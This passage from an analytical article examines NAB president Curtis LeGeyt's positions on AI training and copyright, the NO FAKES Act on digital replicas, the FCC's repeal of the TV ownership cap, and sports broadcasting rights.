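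The difference affects what a station can do. Near-verbatim output makes for a more straightforward copyright complaint than training, where the copying is hidden and the model may never reproduce the work. Technical controls also differ. Google had at first made sites leave its search engine if they wanted to block its Bard chatbot. LeGeyt acknowledged after the hearing that Google had since separated the two. But Lynch said publishers still had to leave Google Search to stay out of its AI answers, which few could afford to do. Coffey compared this to tying, the antitrust term for making a customer accept one product to get another.

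WTAP therefore had a strong complaint that the copied story took the place of its own, since a resident who has read the copy has little reason to visit the station's site. But the example is poor evidence that anyone had trained a model on WTAP's work.

### What the witnesses wanted from Congress

LeGeyt, Coffey and Lynch all thought AI companies should pay for news, but they disagreed about how much Congress needed to do. Lynch wanted Congress to declare that commercial generative AI needs a licence to use copyrighted material in training and output. He thought lawsuits would take too long. TIME's *Experts Warn Congress of Dangers AI Poses to Journalism* (2024) quoted him saying that "many, many media companies" would go out of business before the Supreme Court settled the question.

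Coffey believed that existing law made the copying illegal, and she preferred to leave licensing to the market. But she wanted Congress to make developers record and disclose the copyrighted works they trained on without permission. She also asked Congress to clarify that Section 230, the law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, does not protect AI output. She wanted to stop companies from making a publisher's search ranking depend on whether the publisher let them train on its work.

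LeGeyt asked for less than either of them. He called new legislation "premature" and told senators that if current law clearly applied to generative AI, they should let the "marketplace work". According to Akin Gump's *Summary of Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law Hearing* (2024), he added that Congress might need to intervene if AI companies did not license content as the law required.

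LeGeyt told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that broadcasters had long negotiated with cable and satellite companies, so AI companies had no excuse for calling licensing too complicated. This was an odd example for someone who wanted to leave things to the market, because Congress created both retransmission consent and the compulsory licence. Broadcasters' experience suggests that licensing can work on a large scale after Congress has written the rules.

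LeGeyt, a copyright lawyer by training, may have had other reasons for caution. Any large copyright bill would give the record labels a chance to add the performance royalty. Congress might also create a compulsory licence for AI training, an idea the Copyright Office had raised, which would take away stations' right to refuse. He did not mention either risk at the hearing, so this is a guess about his motives.

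Jarvis rejected the idea that AI companies had taken something they should pay for. He argued that journalists constantly read each other's work and reuse the facts, and that AI should have the same right to read and learn. He reminded the subcommittee that newspapers had once accused radio of stealing their content, and in 1933 pushed broadcasters into an agreement that limited radio to two news updates a day. The precedent was awkward for NAB because it represents the industry that newspapers had accused. Jarvis's argument is a good one about facts, which copyright does not protect, but it does not excuse word-for-word copying of the kind LeGeyt described in Parkersburg.

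Public Knowledge expected courts to rule that training was fair use, and thought existing law could deal with any output that infringed copyright. It urged Congress not to pass a copyright law specifically for news. LeGeyt's advice on that point was similar, although he hoped for the opposite result in court. Public Knowledge also warned that the largest news organisations might get licences while smaller ones did not. Lynch agreed that small companies were at a serious disadvantage.

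LeGeyt still proposed to solve the problem of size with the *Journalism Competition and Preservation Act* (JCPA), which he urged senators to support in his closing remarks. The Senate bill defined access as "acquiring, crawling, or indexing content", which seems broad enough to include collecting text for AI. But it covered only platforms with very large owners. OpenAI probably did not qualify in early 2024, so stations could have used the bill against Google's AI products but not against ChatGPT.

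### Fair use and the first licences

Hawley had voted against the JCPA, but after the hearing he sent LeGeyt questions, most of which invited him to criticise the technology companies. In one, Hawley asked why training AI on published work should not count as fair use, the doctrine that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without permission. When deciding whether a use is fair, courts consider its purpose, the nature of the work, how much of the work the user took, and the effect on the market for the original.

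In *Questions for the Record*, LeGeyt argued that AI companies were using stations' work to create a competing product. But he conceded that fair use is "highly fact-dependent" and said he hoped the courts would "address the inequity of this situation". This was more accurate than Lynch's testimony, which treated market harm as enough to rule out fair use. It is an important factor, but one of four. In its 2025 report on AI training, the Copyright Office also stressed the need for a fact-specific analysis.

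Courts have since reached different results in cases with different facts. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges found in favour of AI companies on fair use in June 2025, although one said that copying works to train AI would often be illegal. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a rival's summaries of legal cases to train a competing search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether training generative AI on copyrighted work is fair use.

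Hawley also asked whether AI companies had sought permission before training on stations' work. LeGeyt replied that some members had heard from large AI platforms interested in licensing, often after the platforms had already used their content. He said he was "not aware of any commercial agreements". Broadcasters were behind other news organisations such as the Associated Press and the German publisher Axel Springer, which already had deals with OpenAI. But some broadcasters were preparing to sell, including Fox, which in the week of the hearing launched Verify, a tool that lets its stations register their content and grant AI platforms the right to use it.

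## Ownership rules, digital replicas and sports rights, 2024 to 2026

LeGeyt kept talking about AI after the January 2024 hearing, but other issues came first. In an interview shortly before that year's NAB Show, TV Tech asked him to name the industry's main challenges (*NAB President*, 2024). He began with the limits on how many television stations a company can own, which he called "desperately in need of modernization", and went on to the JCPA. He then said generative AI "exacerbated" these problems. He wanted AI companies to pay for the station content they train on, and legal guardrails against fake versions of local presenters.

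He also hoped that AI would take over some script writing, production and back-office work, so that staff could spend more time in their communities. An owner could instead use the savings to cut jobs. But LeGeyt said that when he toured stations in his first year as chief executive, he heard about recruitment problems most often, and a small station that can't fill its vacancies has more reason than most to automate.

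NAB extended his contract through 2029 that spring. Malone's *Curtis LeGeyt, NAB President and CEO, Extends Contract* listed some of the causes NAB had pursued under him: fairer competition with big technology companies, AM radio in cars, opposition to the performance royalty, and the new ATSC 3.0 transmission standard. The list did not include AI. Perry Sook, who welcomed the extension as chair of NAB's joint board, also ran Nexstar, a large station group that stood to gain a great deal from looser ownership rules. Two years later, Radio Ink's *A 2026 Radio Halftime Report* (2026) introduced LeGeyt's midyear update as covering AM radio, ownership, the performance royalty and the NAB Show.

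His comments on AI changed little in this period. When Kelly asked him about it in November 2025, he talked about misinformation and distrust of the media, and said humans must be allowed to do the work that only they can do. NAB's policy summary, *Ensuring Trusted Local Journalism Thrives in the Age of AI*, repeats the complaints he made to senators about unpaid copying, missing attribution and faked presenters. Its request that Congress make sure new technologies "do not threaten" local journalism is too vague to vote on.

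These complaints are all about what others do with AI. In 2024 the FCC proposed requiring disclosure of AI in political advertisements, which would have created work for the stations that air them. NAB's policy summary doesn't cover political advertising, so it doesn't show whether NAB's support for guardrails extends to rules that bind its own members.

### The NO FAKES Act

LeGeyt has made the most progress on digital fakes of presenters. In May 2026 Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, introduced a new version of the NO FAKES Act, with eight sponsors from each party. It would give everyone a federal property right over digital replicas of their voice and likeness, defined as highly realistic, computer-generated imitations of an identifiable person.

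The U.S. Senate's *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), in the version the Judiciary Committee sent to the full Senate, would prohibit knowingly publishing or distributing a replica without permission from the person imitated or whoever else holds the right. It would also prohibit offering a product designed or marketed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people. Offering a general-purpose video generator would not be illegal just because a customer used it to imitate a newsreader. Labelling a replica as AI-generated would not be a defence.

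After receiving a valid notice, platforms would have to remove the replica as soon as was feasible, and sites built around user uploads would also have to remove matching copies posted later. The uploader could object in a notarised statement, and the platform could then restore the material after at least 14 days unless the other side sued. The bill would not otherwise require platforms to search for replicas. Section 230 would not shield platforms, because the bill counts as an intellectual property law.

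An individual who broke the law would owe at least $5,000 for each work containing a replica. Most companies would owe at least $25,000, and a platform that had made no good-faith effort to follow the takedown rules could owe up to $750,000. The victim could instead claim their losses and the violator's profits if these came to more.

The exceptions suit broadcasters well. A genuine news, public affairs or sports broadcast could show a replica if the replica was the subject of the story or materially relevant to it, so a station could play a fake video of the mayor while reporting that it was fake. Other exceptions cover documentaries, commentary, satire and parody, though none covers sexually explicit replicas. A station that unknowingly aired a commercial with a faked celebrity endorsement would not be liable if it pulled the commercial promptly after finding out. But the news exception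 probably would not let a station clone a presenter's voice without consent to read the headlines, because the presenter is not the subject of the story.

The bill would have helped with two of the cases LeGeyt described to senators in 2024. The anchors in the faked racist rant could have sent the platform a notice, and the platform would have risked damages if it ignored them. The advertisers who copied Jorge Ramos would also have been liable. But the right would belong to the presenter, so a station would need a licence or the presenter's authority to act. By contrast, the bill lets a record label with an exclusive contract sue over replicas of its artists.

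On 11 June 2026, broadcasters' associations from all 50 states, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico adopted a resolution supporting the bill. In NAB's *Broadcasters Associations Representing all 50 States, D.C. and Puerto Rico* (2026), LeGeyt said it "helps protect what matters most: trust". A week later the Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously, according to *Blackburn, Coons Bipartisan Bill to Protect Individuals and Creators from Deepfakes* (2026), from Senator Marsha Blackburn's office. LeGeyt said in NAB's statement on the vote (2026) that the bill combined safeguards with respect for the First Amendment.

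Several senators who voted for the bill had reservations. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* (2026) reported that the Republicans Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised free-speech concerns, and that Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, noted the duties it placed on platforms. On 30 September Blackburn tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any one senator can block, and Cruz blocked it. According to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz torpedoes fellow Republican's signature bill on the Senate floor* (2026), he worried that the bill might apply to satire from sites such as The Onion, or to the AI-generated images that President Trump shares. Coons replied that it was "the most baked, ready-to-go AI-related bill there is".

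Because the bill protects satire, Cruz's objection is weak as a prediction of how courts would rule, but stronger as a prediction of what platforms would do. A platform that leaves up a replica risks damages if a court later finds it unlawful, but the bill sets no matching penalty for removing a lawful parody. The bill reduces damages for a platform that reasonably believed the material was not a replica but, as worded, not for one that reasonably believed the replica was satire. The main check on abuse is a penalty of at least $25,000 for anyone who sends a notice without considering the exceptions in good faith.

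Cruz's objection left the NO FAKES Act waiting for a Senate vote, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it by then. Senators had also failed to agree on a larger package that would have combined the bill with children's online safety rules and a federal override of state AI laws. The bill itself contains a narrow override, which would displace state claims over replicas in expressive works, but not rights that states already recognised on 2 January 2025 or any state laws on election-related or sexually explicit replicas. NAB accepted this narrow override when it backed the bill, but that doesn't mean it would support a general one.

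### The 39 percent cap

The bill would not address lost advertising or the cost of news. LeGeyt's main solution to those problems was to let station groups grow. The national ownership cap barred a company from owning stations that together reached more than 39 percent of US television households. The FCC counted a station as reaching every household in its market, but halved the figure for stations on UHF channels.

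A company that owns UHF stations in markets with 50 percent of the country's households and VHF stations in other markets with 10 percent reaches 60 percent of households. The FCC counts only half of the UHF share, so the company's total is 35 percent, which is under the cap. A company with only UHF stations could reach 78 percent.

LeGeyt asked for an end to the cap when he testified to the Senate Commerce Committee, which Cruz chairs, on 10 February 2026. He argued that streaming services and technology companies can reach every household, while the law stops broadcasters from doing the same. Streaming accounted for nearly half of television viewing, more than twice the share of broadcast stations. Digital advertising made up about 70 percent of local advertising spending in 2024, and local media companies received only about 15 percent of that digital spending.

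He also showed that television stations' advertising revenue, in 2000 dollars, had fallen from $20.90 billion in 2000 to $8.97 billion in 2025. That 57 percent drop compares a presidential election year, when campaigns buy a lot of airtime, with a year that had no national election. Revenue in 2024, another presidential election year, was $11.94 billion, 43 percent below the 2000 figure. From 2001 to 2025, two years without national elections, revenue fell 49 percent. The series also leaves out retransmission consent fees, which have risen steeply, so stations' total income has held up much better than LeGeyt's chart suggests.

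LeGeyt pointed out that stations in small markets were the worst off. The average station in the 60 smallest markets earned about an eighth as much from advertising as the average station in the ten largest. But a company with a few small-market stations is far below the cap of 39 percent of the country, so repealing the cap helps it mainly by adding a possible buyer for its stations. A separate rule against owning more than two stations in one market probably affects such a company more.

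### Whether bigger groups produce more news

LeGeyt's evidence that viewers would benefit was a chart titled "Scale Leads to More Local News". Between 2011 and 2023, the number of station groups producing local news fell from 140 to 62, while hours of local news rose by 49.7 percent. These trends alone cannot show that one caused the other, but the chart's figures for the years in between allow a rough test. If consolidation caused the growth, news hours should have grown fastest when groups were merging fastest, or soon afterwards.

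| Period | Station groups, average change per year | News hours, average change per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2011–2013 | −3.3% | +4.5% |
| 2013–2016 | −10.8% | +3.5% |
| 2016–2018 | −5.5% | +2.9% |
| 2018–2021 | −7.8% | +3.2% |
| 2021–2023 | −2.3% | +3.3% |

The chart doesn't really support its heading. News hours grew fastest in 2011–2013, when the number of groups was falling fairly slowly, and growth slowed a little after the heavy consolidation of 2013–2016. Five periods are too few to rule out an effect from consolidation, and some of the benefit might take years to appear. Stations may have added newscasts for other reasons, such as the cost of buying other programmes or demand from political advertisers.

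The case for scale is still plausible, because news has high fixed costs and a large group can share weather graphics, a Washington bureau or an investigative team among dozens of stations. LeGeyt cited economists who had found these economies of scale in studies that NAB submitted to the FCC.

Stations that share news can also air more hours of it without doing more reporting. In a footnote, LeGeyt reported that the number of stations originating local news had fallen by 16 in two years, to nearly 700, while those taking their news from another station had risen from 402 to 422. He blamed financial pressure and saw this as a reason to allow larger groups. Critics expect larger groups to rely on shared news too. Anna Gomez, the only Democrat on the FCC, warned that they would shrink newsrooms in search of efficiencies.

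LeGeyt said that many of the loudest opponents were competitors protecting themselves. Cable and satellite companies would rather negotiate retransmission fees with small station owners, and Newsmax, a national cable channel, competes with stations for viewers. He was right about their interests, but NAB's members have just as much at stake. A larger owner can threaten to withdraw more stations at once, which would help it win higher fees that cable and satellite customers could end up paying.

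He did not mention AI in his written testimony. He referred repeatedly to "Big Tech", but as a rival for viewers, sports rights and advertising. Two years earlier he had told TV Tech that AI was making the industry's economic problems worse. He evidently didn't think he needed that argument to win on ownership rules.

### The FCC repeals the cap

The FCC voted 2 to 1 on 6 August 2026 to repeal the cap. The repeal, which also removes the UHF discount, takes effect on 11 January 2027, according to the Federal Register (2026). The FCC will now review large mergers case by case and decide whether each serves localism, competition and a range of viewpoints. Its chairman, Brendan Carr, said that without action local stations risked "going the way of newspapers", Johnson (2026) reported in Deadline's *FCC Removes Key Limit On Media Ownership*. Gomez said the FCC was "trading a squeeze from Big Tech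 for a squeeze from Big Media".

The courts may still have to decide whether the FCC had the power to do this. In 1996 Congress told the FCC to raise the cap to 35 percent. The FCC raised it again in 2003, to 45 percent, and Congress responded the next year by changing the figure to 39 percent and taking the cap out of the FCC's regular reviews of its ownership rules. LeGeyt argued that Congress had only told the FCC to modify its own rule. He also argued that the FCC could still review the cap even though it no longer had to, and compared this to someone who isn't required to cook dinner but is still allowed to.

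Opponents think Congress itself settled the number. Tom DeLay, the former House Republican leader who negotiated the 39 percent figure, wrote that agencies "cannot defy or modify laws enacted by Congress". Michael O'Rielly, a former Republican FCC commissioner, agrees, and Cruz has also expressed doubts.

LeGeyt has the stronger argument on the text alone, which never says that the FCC may not change the cap, but the history favours his opponents. Congress had just overruled the FCC's choice of 45 percent, and on LeGeyt's reading the FCC could have immediately restored it. The FCC relied partly on a federal appeals court's view that the earlier 35 percent figure was only a "starting point", but the court ruled in 2002, before Congress chose 39 percent. Chris Ruddy, the chief executive of Newsmax, has said he is "prepared to litigate".

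Sook's company, Nexstar, obtained a waiver from the FCC's media bureau to merge with Tegna without waiting for the cap to be repealed. The merger created a group of about 260 stations that covers 80 percent of the country. The deal closed, but a judge ordered Nexstar to keep the two businesses separate while state attorneys general and DirecTV pursue an antitrust case. Antitrust law can still stop a merger even without a cap, and LeGeyt spent his early career working on antitrust reviews of mergers.

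### Sports rights

In his Senate testimony, LeGeyt said broadcasters needed to be bigger partly so that they could bid for live sport, which is moving to subscription services. The Sports Broadcasting Act of 1961 lets the teams in a league sell their television rights together without breaching antitrust law. In June 2026, LeGeyt told a House Judiciary subcommittee that Congress should confirm that this exemption covers only deals with companies that will show the games on broadcast television, as TV Tech's *NAB's LeGeyt Urges Congress to Limit NFL's Antitrust Exemption* reported.

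If Congress agreed, the National Football League could still sell a package of games to a broadcast network as it does now. A joint sale to Amazon or Netflix would risk an antitrust suit, which would put streaming services at a disadvantage in the bidding. LeGeyt argued that the exemption was a bargain that gave the public wide access to games in return. He cited estimates that watching every NFL game now costs a fan well over $1,000 a season. Gomez, who also testified, shared his concern but said any real change to the law would have to come from Congress.

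The bargain is a reasonable explanation for why leagues have the exemption. But LeGeyt's position is hard to reconcile with his case against the ownership cap. He objected that the cap treated broadcasters differently from streaming services, yet on sports rights he wanted a rule that favoured broadcasters. NAB was also asking Congress to narrow the leagues' antitrust exemption after spending years asking for a new exemption for broadcasters and publishers in the JCPA.

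### Pressure over licences

While NAB was pressing the FCC to repeal the cap, the FCC was also putting pressure on broadcasters, beginning an early review of ABC's station licences in April 2026. Such a review makes an owner worry about its right to broadcast well before its licences are due for renewal. Cablefax reported that NAB took a day to respond and then called for predictability.

That was a mild answer from an association whose members all depend on licences. One likely reason is that NAB needed Carr's vote on the cap, which was less than four months away. Its members may also have disagreed about how hard to push. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

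Since the repeal, large station groups have depended more on the FCC's goodwill. Under the cap, a company could calculate whether a merger would put it over the limit. Now it has to persuade the FCC that the deal is in the public interest, a much looser test. One expert warned that this would allow Carr to shake down broadcasters (Manfredi, 2026, *FCC Killed the Broadcast TV Ownership Cap*). LeGeyt got the repeal he asked for in February, but it gives the largest groups less of the predictability that NAB asked for in April.

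On 22 October Gomez appealed directly to LeGeyt, urging NAB to warn the whole industry about "a threat that is now actively targeting broadcasters across the country", according to Cablefax. She wanted a much louder response than NAB had given over ABC.
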